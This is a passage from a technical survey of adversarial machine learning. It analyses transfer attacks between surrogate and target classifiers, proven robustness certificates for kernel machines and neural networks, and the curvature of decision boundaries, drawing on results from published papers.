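where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack would raise the loss by ε‖g‖, so the transferred attack achieves a fraction cos θ of that. The length of ĝ has dropped out. The target's slope affects the result, but only the direction of the surrogate's gradient does. With an L∞ budget, the attacker uses only the signs of ĝ, and the loss rises by ε gᵀsign(ĝ), compared with ε‖g‖₁ for a direct attack.

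Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and ε is 0.1.

| Gradient the attacker follows | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rise in target's loss, L2 step | Rise in target's loss, L∞ step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), direct attack | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| (12, 5) | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| (12, −5) | 0.25 | 0.12 | −0.10 |

When the surrogate's gradient is (12, 5), its L∞ step works as well as a direct attack on the target, because the signs of the two models' gradients all agree. When the surrogate's gradient is (12, −5), the L2 step still helps the attack a little, but the L∞ step raises the target's confidence in the correct class.

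If the target's gradient were (0.3, 0.4), every rise would be a tenth as large, but the target wouldn't necessarily be harder to fool. If its score is linear, with value m at x and slope s, the robust radius is m/s, and an attack along the surrogate's gradient has to travel m/(s cos θ). Rescaling the score changes neither distance. With a cosine of 0.25, the attacker has to go about four times as far as necessary, however far away the target's boundary is.

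Both approximations require low curvature over the length of the step. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which studies attacks on models that process both images and text, still uses the same kind of analysis. Its theoretical guarantee covers a single gradient step and assumes a limit on how fast the target model's gradient changes.

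### Weakly and strongly regularised models

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on models that differ in regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps a model's weights small. For each type of model they trained a weakly and a strongly regularised version with similar accuracy. They then measured three quantities:

- The size of the target's input gradients, ‖g‖ for an L2 attack.
- Gradient alignment, which is cos θ.
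- The variability of the surrogate's loss. This is the variance of the loss at a given input when the surrogate is retrained on different samples from the same source.

The main experiment used MNIST 8s and 9s, and the target and surrogate models were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. The attack used many steps to maximize confidence in the wrong class within a limit on the L2 size of the perturbation. The table gives error rates averaged over ten repetitions. The transfer columns are also averaged over twelve target models, including two random forests.

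| Model | Direct attack, ε = 1: weakly regularised | Direct attack, ε = 1: strongly regularised | As surrogate, ε = 2: weakly regularised | As surrogate, ε = 2: strongly regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96% | 19% | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 60% | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier | 100% | 83% | 21% | 43% |
| RBF SVM | 17% | 10% | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 31% | 21% | 56% | 66% |

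Without an attack, all these models had error rates of 1% to 3%. In every row, strong regularisation made the model harder to attack directly and more useful as a surrogate. The strongly regularised models had smaller input gradients, and their loss varied less from one training set to another. An attack on them was therefore less likely to exploit a quirk that the target didn't share.

A transferred attack can make the more vulnerable of two classifiers look safer, as happened with the linear SVMs. With ε = 1, a direct attack raised the weakly regularised SVM's error to 96% and the strongly regularised SVM's to 19%. Attacks computed on surrogates with the same settings as their targets but different training images raised the errors to only 9% and 14%, reversing the order. The average cosine between the gradients of two SVMs that differed only in their training images was 0.14 under weak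 regularisation and 0.88 under strong regularisation. Using the strongly regularised surrogate for both targets gives the right order, with errors of 28% for the weakly regularised SVM and 14% for the strongly regularised one.

Across pairs of models, the cosine correlated at 0.91 with the ratio of transferred to direct error. On the Drebin malware data, where the attacker could only add features to an app, the correlation was 0.69. Regularisation had a similar effect there. With five added features, a direct attack evaded the weakly regularised RBF SVM 49% of the time and the strongly regularised one 17% of the time. With 30 added features, transferred attacks had an average evasion rate of 51% when the weakly regularised SVM was the surrogate and 62% when the strongly regularised one was.

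These results are about the size of the weights, not the lengthscale. On MNIST, Demontis and colleagues used the same γ of 0.01 (a lengthscale of 7.1) for both RBF SVMs and changed only C, from 100 to 1. They also warn against comparing gradient sizes between different types of model.

Random forests are an exception to the first-order account. Their output is constant between thresholds, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere and the formula predicts no effect. But on MNIST, transferred attacks with ε = 1 raised their error from 2% to between 43% and 54%. One tree labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes nearly every pixel slightly, so it crosses many such thresholds. On Drebin, where the attack changed only a few features, the forests were much more robust.

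### Close boundaries with unrelated gradients

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *TRS* that attacks can still transfer between models with low gradient alignment. Two decision boundaries can run very close together even if the gradients are nearly perpendicular almost everywhere. For example, the decision functions x₂ and x₂ + 0.01 sin(1000x₁) never differ by more than 0.01, but the cosine between their gradients is typically about 0.14. Any change that moves x₂ from above 0.01 to below −0.01 therefore fools both classifiers.

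This is possible because the second function has a curvature of up to 10,000. Yang and colleagues therefore consider alignment together with smoothness. They call a model β-smooth if the gradient of its loss changes by at most β per unit of distance, which limits its function curvature. They prove an upper bound on transfer, which implies that smooth models with perpendicular gradients share few adversarial examples. Their lower bound has roughly the form

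probability of transfer ≥ A − B√(1 − S)

where S is the lowest cosine between the two gradients at any input. Greater curvature reduces A and increases B, which weakens the guarantee.

The lower bound explains the direction of the effect better than its size. With the simplifications Yang and colleagues use to interpret it, the bound is positive only if the cosine exceeds 0.5 at every input. A ReLU network also has no finite β, because its gradient jumps between linear pieces.

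The practical result is a method for training ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. The method penalises curvature as well as alignment between the networks' gradients. Yang and colleagues report that their ensembles withstood eight white-box attacks better than six earlier ensemble defences did.

### Smooth surrogates and similar surrogates

An attacker wants a surrogate that is smooth and has gradients similar to the target's, but training for one property can harm the other. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied this trade-off through adversarial training in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*. Networks trained on slightly perturbed images made better surrogates than ordinary networks, but larger perturbations made them worse again.

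They measured smoothness as the average largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss, so in their work a smoother network has lower curvature. Curvature fell steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, while similarity to the targets' gradients kept falling. This would explain why transfer first improves and then declines. They suggest that similarity falls because adversarial training uses images unlike real ones, which shifts the data the network learns from.

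The next table averages their CIFAR-10 results over four ordinarily trained targets. The attacker ran PGD on the surrogate within an L∞ budget.

| Training of the surrogate | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 81% |
| Label smoothing | 35% | 50% |
| Adversarial training | 57% | 87% |
| Penalty on the slope of the loss | 60% | 95% |
| Penalty on the slope of the logits | 74% | 94% |
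| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 76% | 97% |
| SAM and penalty on the slope of the logits | 81% | 98% |

Label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly uncertain labels, reduced curvature but also made the network's gradients less similar to the target models', and attacks transferred much less well. SAM searches for weights around which the training loss stays low, so it controls curvature with respect to the weights. It reduced input curvature less than the slope penalties did, but produced gradients more like the targets'. Combining SAM with a penalty on the slope of the logits gave the highest attack success rates.

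Smoothness seems to matter more for larger changes to the input. Against one target, DenseNet121, attacks from a surrogate trained with a penalty on the slope of its loss succeeded less often than attacks from an ordinary surrogate at 4/255 (64% against 71%), but more often at 8/255 (97% against 93%). This is expected, because linear approximations are less accurate over longer steps. Zhang and colleagues also qualify the advice of Demontis and colleagues to use strongly regularised surrogates, because attacks from the smoothest adversarially trained networks in Zhang's study transferred poorly.

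More recent work shows how much such findings depend on the choice of models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) took ten networks from a ranking of 68 defended CIFAR-10 models and found no clear relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transfer, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5. Ten networks are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and all of them were defended, so the test doesn't cover the effect of giving an undefended surrogate a little robustness. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, confirms that the surrogate's training affects transfer, but reports that attacks that succeed against ordinary targets don't always succeed against defended ones.

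A smooth surrogate can also get around gradient masking. Demontis and colleagues note that attacking a smoother model may find better optima of the target's function than attacking the target directly. Transferring attacks from an SVM with a wider kernel may therefore be another way to test the narrow-kernel SVMs on which Han and Rubinstein saw gradient descent get stuck.

### Rougher targets

A defender can choose the target's smoothness but not the surrogate's. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied the learning rate, which scales each update to a network's weights during training, and found that lower rates produced networks with higher input curvature. They tested each CIFAR-10 network against two attacks, both within an L∞ budget of 8/255. The transfer attack was computed on ten other networks, and the query attack searched randomly using the target's scores,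 with a limit of 500 queries.

| Learning rate | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, transferred attack | Accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |

The transfer attack and the query attack rank the networks in opposite orders. The network with the lowest learning rate looks safest against the transfer attack, but the query attack finds more adversarial examples for it than for the others within the same budget, so its resistance to transfer is not evidence that it has a larger robust radius.

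Zimmer and Karame explain the result with an upper bound on transfer, which they say falls as the target's curvature rises. But in their printed formula, higher curvature raises the bound if everything else stays the same. The bound falls only if the gradients also become dissimilar enough to compensate. They did measure lower similarity, which is a more convincing explanation than curvature alone. The attacker's surrogates all had default training settings, so attacks from surrogates trained at a low learning rate might transfer better to the rougher targets.

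Roughness can help a classifier resist transferred attacks, but a smooth classifier can also resist them, along with query attacks. Adversarial training usually lowers curvature, and an adversarially trained network had 69% accuracy under the transferred attack and 68% under the query attack. Zimmer and Karame's best single network, found by searching over several training settings, had 51% and 30%. The two networks had almost the same accuracy on unmodified images.

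### Smallest changes and confident mistakes

An attack that finds the smallest change that fools the surrogate stops at the surrogate's boundary, and that change may be too small to fool another model. Suppose the surrogate and the target are both linear near x, both have a robust radius of 1, and the cosine between their gradients is 0.8. The smallest change that fools the surrogate has length 1. The target's boundary is 1/0.8 = 1.25 away in that direction, so the change fails to fool the target. It would fail for any cosine below 1, even though the two models are equally vulnerable.

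The same direction works if the attacker continues for another 0.25. Confident mistakes transfer better because they lie farther past the surrogate's boundary, so they can still fool the target when the two boundaries differ. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, κ controls this extra distance. For a linear surrogate, the distance is κ divided by the slope of the difference between the two logits. Moving 0.25 past the boundary requires κ = 0.25 if that slope is 1, but κ = 2.5 if it is 10. The same κ therefore moves an input farther past the boundary of a flat surrogate than past that of a steep one.

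Regularisation also affects the size of the smallest change that fools a classifier. For one digit in the experiments of Demontis and colleagues, the smallest change that fooled a linear SVM was 0.45 with weak regularisation and 1.7 with strong regularisation. An attack that minimises distance will therefore tend to produce smaller changes on the weakly regularised surrogate, and their direction also tends to be less useful.

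*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* describes the gap between direct and transferred success as a sign that attacks overfit the surrogate. More optimisation can worsen this overfitting if it finds places where the surrogate's boundary happens to bend towards the input. It can also improve transfer if the extra steps increase confidence within a fixed perturbation budget, as in the attacks used by Demontis and colleagues.

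The usual labels "weak" and "optimised" can therefore be misleading in a comparison based only on transfer. In the linear example, a single step of length 2 fools both models, while the optimised attack fools only the surrogate. Under direct attack, the optimised method would succeed with a change half as large. Grosse and colleagues' comparison of long and short lengthscales has the same problem.

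A fairer comparison would give all attacks the same budget and plot their success against distance. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, found that studies often don't make such one-to-one comparisons. A fairer comparison would also use several surrogates. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that the common test with a single undefended surrogate can overestimate how well an attack transfers, because a high success rate can also come from the choice of surrogate.

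## What proven bounds say about lengthscale and curvature

An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so only a proof can rule one out. If a proof shows that no change smaller than r can alter a prediction, then every attack limited to such changes fails, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The proven radius r is called a certificate.

A small certificate may mean that an adversarial example is close, or only that the proof is loose. Lengthscale and curvature affect how loose the proof is, so comparing certificates takes as much care as comparing attacks.

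### A guarantee from the kernel

Functions of the form f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) belong to a space with its own inner product and norm. The norm is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

In this space, the value f(x) equals the inner product of f with the kernel centred at x. The difference f(x) − f(x′) is therefore the inner product of f with the difference between two kernels, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most ‖f‖ times the norm of that difference. For the RBF kernel, the squared norm of the difference is

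2 − 2 exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²)) ≤ ‖x − x′‖² / ℓ²

because 1 − e⁻ᵗ is never more than t. This gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖x − x′‖ / ℓ

An attacker has to bring the score to zero to change the class, so the robust radius is at least |f(x)| · ℓ / ‖f‖. The inequality also holds for a support vector machine, because the offset b cancels in the difference between two scores.

For a fixed ‖f‖, the formula gives a larger guarantee at longer lengthscales, but ‖f‖ also depends on ℓ. In the example with training points at 1 and −1, ‖f‖² is twice the weight w. The table gives the guarantee for the point at 1, where the score is 1.

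| Lengthscale ℓ | Norm ‖f‖ | Guaranteed radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.13 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.18 | 1 |

The guarantee shrinks by a factor of more than five although the boundary never moves, so the shorter lengthscale here weakens the proof without making the classifier more vulnerable. At ℓ = 0.25 the score drops steeply close to the training point, then levels off and reaches zero only at x = 0. The inequality limits only how fast the score can fall, so it must also hold for a function that keeps falling at the same steep rate.

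Flattening the function doesn't improve the guarantee either. Setting C = 1 at ℓ = 4 makes the score 8.5 times smaller everywhere, but ‖f‖ shrinks by the same factor, so the guarantee remains 0.97.

More training points usually loosen the bound further. If n training points are so far apart that their kernels barely overlap, fitting the labels requires weights of about ±1, and ‖f‖ is about √n. For 500 such images and ℓ = 1, the guaranteed radius around a training image is 0.045, but the boundary lies roughly halfway to the nearest image of the other class, which may be several units away.

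### Limits on the slope near the input

A bound that uses only the slopes near the input can be tighter. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, prove such a bound for any differentiable classifier. With two classes and the L2 norm, it says that for every distance R

r ≥ min( |f(x)| / (largest slope within R of x), R )

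One then chooses the R that gives the best result. In the two-point example, the guarantees for the point at 1 become 0.97, 0.76 and 0.41 for ℓ = 4, 1 and 0.25. They still fall with the lengthscale, but less steeply.

The older alternative is a global Lipschitz bound, which divides the score by a limit on the slope over the whole input space. Hein and Andriushchenko object that an ideal robust classifier would be almost constant within each class and change sharply between classes, so the global limit would mostly reflect the sharp change. For example, tanh(10x) has a robust radius of 1 at x = 1. Its largest slope anywhere is 10, so the global bound guarantees a radius of only 0.1, while the local bound guarantees 0.83. In networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Hein and Andriushchenko obtained local guarantees up to eight times larger than the global ones.

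For kernel machines, the largest slope near an image is hard to compute exactly. Hein and Andriushchenko bound the contribution of each pair of training points separately and add the results, a method they call "quite pessimistic". Because the calculation was slow, they ran it only for the best setting of each model, so their guarantees don't show a trend with the lengthscale.

They also doubt that the kernel norm is the right quantity to penalise in training, because it restrains high-order derivatives that they consider irrelevant to robustness. On MNIST, they instead penalised differences between the class scores' gradients at the training images. This penalty gave lower test error than the kernel norm, and attacks needed larger changes to succeed.

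### How many pixels a confident mistake requires

Smith and colleagues prove a different kind of bound for Gaussian process classifiers. It is an L0 bound, which means it counts how many inputs are changed, and it holds for every possible starting point, not just one test image. They chose L0 because a real attacker may control only a few inputs, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign.

The bound covers only confident misclassification. Smith and colleagues reason that a self-driving car that is 55% sure a light is green should stop anyway, so the dangerous case is a change from a confident "red" to a confident "green". They define confidence relative to the training data, so the attacker must move the score from the 5th percentile of the training scores to the 95th, or the reverse. Under a fixed threshold such as 95% probability, a classifier would count as robust if its function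 were too flat ever to reach the threshold.

Smith and colleagues calculate the bound in four steps:

1. They choose one pixel and find how much each training point's kernel term could raise the score as that pixel changes. This is possible because the RBF kernel is a product of one factor per pixel.
2. They cut the pixel's range into slices and compute the largest rise for each run of neighbouring slices. Without slices, they would have to add together rises that occur at different places. For four well-separated kernels in a row, the true maximum rise is about 1, but the unsliced bound is 4.
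3. What remains is a weighted sum of kernels over all the other pixels, and they need an upper limit on its peak. They first replace pairs of positive and negative kernels with single positive ones that are at least as high. They then project the points onto a few dimensions, which can only bring them closer together and so raise the sum. Finally they evaluate the sum on a grid and enlarge the highest value to allow for a peak between grid points.
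4. They repeat this for every pixel, sort the results, and add up the largest until the total reaches the gap between the two percentiles.

The lengthscale also affects how loose this proof is. With grid spacing s and lengthscale ℓ in d dimensions, the enlargement factor in the third step is exp(s²d/(8ℓ²)). In three dimensions, this factor is 1.5 when the lengthscale equals the spacing and 4.5 when it is half the spacing.

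For MNIST zeros and ones, with 475 usable pixels, the 2022 journal version and the 2019 preprint give the same results.

| Lengthscale | Gap between the percentiles | Pixels an attacker must change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 12.5 | at least 15 |
| 10 | 4.9 | at least 76 |
| 21.5 | 3.5 | at least 44 |
| 46.4 | 2.5 | at least 58 |

Between ℓ = 2.2 and ℓ = 10, the gap the attacker has to cross shrinks by about 60%. The limit on each pixel's effect shrinks much more, from about 0.84 to 0.065, averaged over the pixels that matter most. Beyond ℓ = 10 there is no steady trend. These are lower bounds, so the true order of the four classifiers could be different.

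Attacks can show how tight such bounds are. For a zero-or-one classifier with ℓ = 4, Smith and colleagues proved that a confident mistake requires changing at least 3 pixels, and their attack succeeded on some images by changing 5. The usual JSMA step, which sets a pixel to its extreme value, often moved the image away from all the training data, where the score returns to zero. Their attack therefore searched each pixel's range for the most damaging value.

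This result also shows that the lengthscale alone doesn't determine robustness. Five pixels can be enough at ℓ = 4, but the classifier with ℓ = 2.2 in the table requires at least 15. The classifiers must differ in some other way, perhaps in kernel variance. The variance at ℓ = 4 was 202, which allows very large weights.

On the banknote data, which have only four inputs, the shortest lengthscale gave better accuracy and a stronger guarantee than intermediate lengthscales. Smith and colleagues suggest that at short lengthscales robustness depends on where the training data lie. At some lengthscales an attacker had to change at least two inputs, while for logistic regression changing one might be enough. On the spam data, neither model had a useful guarantee.

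A weak guarantee sometimes reflects a vulnerable classifier. On credit applications, Smith and colleagues varied the number of representative points that summarise the training data. With two points, changing one input could raise the score by at most 1.6, less than the 2.3 needed for a confident mistake. With ten points, the limit was 71 and the increase needed was only 1.3. Tests on five million pairs of inputs showed that changing one input could actually cause a confident mistake when the classifier used six or more representative points.

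Smith and colleagues also tried the exponential kernel, which produces much rougher functions than the RBF kernel. On small MNIST images, they proved that a successful attack on the RBF classifier must change at least two pixels, but they could not rule out a one-pixel attack on the exponential one. They suspect that steep parts of the function are mainly responsible for the weaker guarantee, but their method also has to approximate the exponential kernel by a sum of seven RBF kernels, which loosens the bound. The result is compatible with Yadav and colleagues' finding that rougher kernels resisted attacks better, because failing to rule out a one-pixel attack doesn't show that one exists.

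### Searching a whole neighbourhood

Branch and bound can close the gap between proven bounds and attack results. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, apply it to a box containing every change an attacker may make to a test input. They compute a lower limit on the predicted class's probability anywhere in the box and evaluate the actual probability at a few points. They then split the box in two and repeat, always continuing with the part that has the lowest limit, and the limits tighten as the boxes shrink.

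With two classes, the input is safe if the lower limit is above 0.5. If the probability at one of the evaluated points is below 0.5, that point is an adversarial example. The procedure always finds the minimum to within a chosen error. It also accounts for the model's uncertainty, which Smith and colleagues' method doesn't.

Blaas and colleagues compared this branch and bound search with a one-step gradient attack on Gaussian process classifiers. On a synthetic problem with two inputs, they chose a point where the gradient leads away from the boundary, much like x = 2 in the two-point example with ℓ = 1. The gradient attack failed with every budget, while branch and bound found adversarial examples. The same happened with two MNIST images, an 8 in which ten pixels could change and a 3 in which three could. The gradient attack failed even when those pixels could take any value. On spam, the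 classifier was almost linear around the chosen email, so a single gradient gave a good attack direction.

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to more kernels and added an example using an image of a shirt from Fashion-MNIST. On that image, the gradient attack did change the class, but it underestimated how far the probability could fall. These examples prove that gradient attacks can miss adversarial examples in Gaussian process classifiers. But they cover only a few selected inputs, so they don't show how often this happens, and an attack with more steps or random restarts might have succeeded.

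The computation that branch and bound needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs that may change, which is why the image tests let only a few pixels vary. This makes it impractical to certify all 784 pixels of an MNIST image at once.

Patanè and colleagues also found that, on the synthetic data and MNIST, classifiers trained with expectation propagation were about five times as robust as those trained with Laplace's approximation. But their measure of robustness here was the difference between the highest and lowest probability in the box. Scaling down the scores would reduce that difference without moving the boundary, so the result doesn't establish that the boundary is farther away.

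### Turning a curvature limit into a certificate

For deep networks, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derive an L2 certificate from a limit on function curvature. Let f be the correct class's logit minus another class's logit, and x₀ the original input. The nearest point on the boundary between the two classes solves

minimise ½‖x − x₀‖² subject to f(x) = 0

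This is hard because f can bend in complicated ways. Singla and Feizi replace the condition with a penalty of weight η:

D(η) = minimum over x of ½‖x − x₀‖² + η f(x)

The penalty is zero on the boundary, so D(η) is at most ½r². Any positive D(η) therefore gives a certificate of √(2D(η)), provided the minimum found is the true minimum.

A curvature limit guarantees this. Suppose the Hessian of f never has an eigenvalue below −K. The distance term curves upwards by 1 in every direction, and for positive η the penalty curves downwards by at most ηK. If η is at most 1/K, the sum never curves downwards, so it has no false minima and gradient descent finds the lowest value. This argument relies on a limit that holds everywhere, unlike the quadratic approximation used by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

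If the minimum lies exactly on the boundary, it is the nearest adversarial example for that pair of classes, so the same calculation finds an attack and proves that no smaller perturbation would work for that pair.

In the two-point example, with the best allowed η, the method guarantees a radius of 1.00 at ℓ = 4, 0.99 at ℓ = 1 and 0.35 at ℓ = 0.25. It guarantees a larger radius than the local slope bound at ℓ = 1 but not at ℓ = 0.25, where K is 16. Even the tightest possible curvature limit gives a poor certificate for a function that drops quickly and then levels off.

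K is hard to determine in a deep network. Singla and Feizi calculate an upper bound on K for networks of any depth from the sizes of the weight matrices and the largest first and second derivatives of the activation function. The calculation multiplies quantities from successive layers, so the bound can become very loose in deep networks. The method also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

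They compared their certificates with those of CROWN, an earlier method that bounds the network's output above and below by simpler functions. The table gives the average certified L2 radius for MNIST networks with sigmoid units, trained with and without a small penalty on the curvature limit.

| Layers | Ordinary network, CROWN | Ordinary network, curvature | With penalty, CROWN | With penalty, curvature |
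|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.41 | 1.05 |

For the ordinary four-layer network, the curvature method certified a radius of only 0.005, but CROWN certified 0.20. The curvature certificate therefore underestimated the network's robustness by a factor of about 40, much as the short lengthscale did in the two-point example.

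The penalty increased the four-layer network's curvature certificate more than 200-fold and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Much of the increase may come from a tighter proof. CROWN's certificate, which doesn't depend on the curvature limit, only doubled. This doubling is some evidence that the network became more robust, though CROWN's proof may also have become tighter.

Singla and Feizi also used the curvature penalty while training networks on the adversarial examples that their method finds. At an L2 radius of 1.58, they certified 70% of MNIST images for a two-layer network and 53% for a four-layer one. Methods based on interval bounds, which track the range of values each unit can take, reached about 45% at both depths. All these networks were small and fully connected, and the advantage shrank with depth.

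### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of analysing the network. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and predicts the class that the network chooses most often. If the network chooses that class with probability p, which must be above one half, the usual certificate in the L2 norm is

r ≥ σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.977, the certified radius is 1.

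This certificate depends only on the predicted classes, so the slopes of the score, which weakened the other proofs, do not affect it. In the two-point example, the predicted classes are the same at every lengthscale. With σ = 0.5, the noise leaves the point at 1 on the correct side of zero 97.7% of the time, so the certificate is 1 whether ℓ is 4 or 0.25.

But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. It is also statistical, because one has to estimate p from samples. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 noisy copies of an image to the same class, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence can't exceed 3.8σ. A larger σ raises this limit but also makes the images harder to classify.

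Smoothing averages the network's output over the noise, which limits the slope and curvature of the result. σ sets these limits much as the lengthscale does for a single kernel. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proves that every classifier smoothed in this way has a curvature-like limit, and uses the gradient of p to enlarge the certificate. The new certificate is the largest that can be proved from p and its gradient, but it is only modestly larger than the one from p alone.

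The shape of the boundary matters more. The usual certificate is exact when the original network's boundary is flat, as in the two-point example, because p then determines the distance to it. With a bent boundary, the same p is compatible with different distances, so the certificate must assume the shortest. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) measures how far the certificate falls short of the best possible one for cone-shaped boundaries and boundaries made of two flat pieces. The gap widens as the boundary bends more sharply and as the number of input dimensions grows. Combining measurements from several noise distributions can narrow the gap without changing the smoothed classifier or its accuracy.

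## The curvature of decision boundaries in deep networks

The usual certificate from randomised smoothing is exact only for a flat boundary, so it matters how much the boundaries of trained networks bend. Two well-known explanations of adversarial examples seem to conflict on this point, since in one the cause is that networks are too linear and in the other it is that their boundaries curve.

### The linear explanation

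Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too linearly, whereas early explanations attributed the vulnerability to extreme nonlinearity. They point out that an FGSM step of ε shifts a linear score with weights w by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and usually grows with the number of inputs. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 in a pixel, but thousands of differences that small can together change the predicted class.

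The effects of random noise on the score mostly cancel rather than add up in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with random noise of ±0.25 in every pixel, and FGSM still caused an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%. When they moved an image along its FGSM direction, the logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong class persisted over a wide range of ε. They conclude that adversarial examples fill broad regions, and that the direction of a change matters more than its starting point.

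High dimension alone doesn't make a classifier vulnerable, however. The L∞ robust radius of a linear classifier is |f(x)|/‖w‖₁. Splitting every pixel into four copies, each with a quarter of the weight, quadruples the number of inputs but leaves |f(x)| and ‖w‖₁ unchanged, so the radius stays the same.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, also dispute the linear explanation. They attribute adversarial examples to the angle at which the boundary meets the surface the data lie on. For example, if all the data have x₂ = 0, the scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ classify them identically, but at the point (1, 0) the L2 robust radius is 1 for the first score and about 0.1 for the second. Both boundaries are flat, so a classifier can be very vulnerable without any curvature.

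*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests whether a network is linear between an image and its adversarial example. The path between them crossed many of the network's linear pieces, and paths in FGSM directions crossed more than paths in random directions did. This disproves exact linearity but not approximate linearity, since a function whose slope changes often but only slightly can still be almost linear.

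### A boundary that wraps around the input

In an n-dimensional input space, the boundary can bend differently in each of n − 1 perpendicular directions along its surface. The principal curvatures are the curvatures found by first choosing the direction in which the boundary curves most, then repeatedly choosing the direction of greatest curvature perpendicular to the earlier ones. For a sphere of radius R, they all have magnitude 1/R.

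Curvature is defined here as positive where the boundary wraps around the original input and negative where it bends away. The same sphere therefore has positive curvature for a point inside it and negative curvature for a point outside.

Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance 1. The table gives the distance to the boundary in other directions for a flat boundary and for spheres of radius 2.

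| Angle from the nearest direction | Boundary wraps around the input | Flat boundary | Boundary bends away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| 60° | 1.30 | 2.00 | never met |
| 90° | 1.73 | never met | never met |

The robust radius is 1 in all three cases. Positive curvature adds dangerous directions without bringing the nearest adversarial example any closer.

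If an input's robust radius is r, the boundary's positive curvature at the point nearest the input, where it bends around the input, can't exceed 1/r, because a tighter bend would bring another part of the boundary closer. Negative curvature, where the boundary bends away from the input, has no such limit.

### One change that fools most images

A universal perturbation is a single change that makes a classifier mislabel most images it is added to. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) ask what shape of decision boundary makes small universal perturbations possible.

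The analysis first assumes flat boundaries. With two balanced classes and one flat boundary, a change that pushes images of one class across the boundary pushes images of the other class further from it, so it fools only half the images. The flat-boundary theorem therefore lets the attacker add the change to some images and subtract it from others. If the boundary normals near all the images lie roughly in an m-dimensional subspace, a change of about √m times the robust radius is enough to fool most of them. For a linear classifier with ten classes, m is at most 9. In deep networks the normals spread over more dimensions, which weakens the guarantee.

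The second theorem assumes that there is an m-dimensional subspace in which the boundary wraps around most images in most directions. A single change then fools all but a small share δ of the images, apart from a further allowance for directions that don't curve enough. If the robust radius is 1, the size of this change is at most

√(2 log(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

For a sphere of radius R, κ in this formula is 1/(2R). With R = 2, the second term is 2, which is close to the 1.73 in the table. The first term shrinks as the subspace grows.

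To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the Hessians at boundary points near 100 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the directions of greatest positive curvature. Random vectors from this subspace fooled LeNet, a small convolutional network, on nearly 85% of new images. The vectors were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool most images. An earlier algorithm that searched for universal perturbations directly needed at least 2,000 training images to reach a similar success rate. Random vectors from the subspace of boundary normals fooled fewer images, which favours the curved model over the flat one.

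The result of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues is largely compatible with the linear explanation, although they present it as contrary. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why a small change along the gradient can move the score a long way, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain why a single change can fool the classifier on many images, which depends on how the boundary bends in directions along its surface. A classifier's score can change linearly along the gradient even when its boundary is curved. For example, the score ‖x‖ − 2 rises at a constant rate along every ray from the origin, and its boundary is a sphere.

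### Why random noise is so much weaker

The sphere in the table is a poor model of a whole network. In thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the nearest boundary point, so if the boundary curved around the input with radius 2 in every direction, random noise of length about 1.7 would usually change the class. Noise would then be almost as dangerous as an attack.

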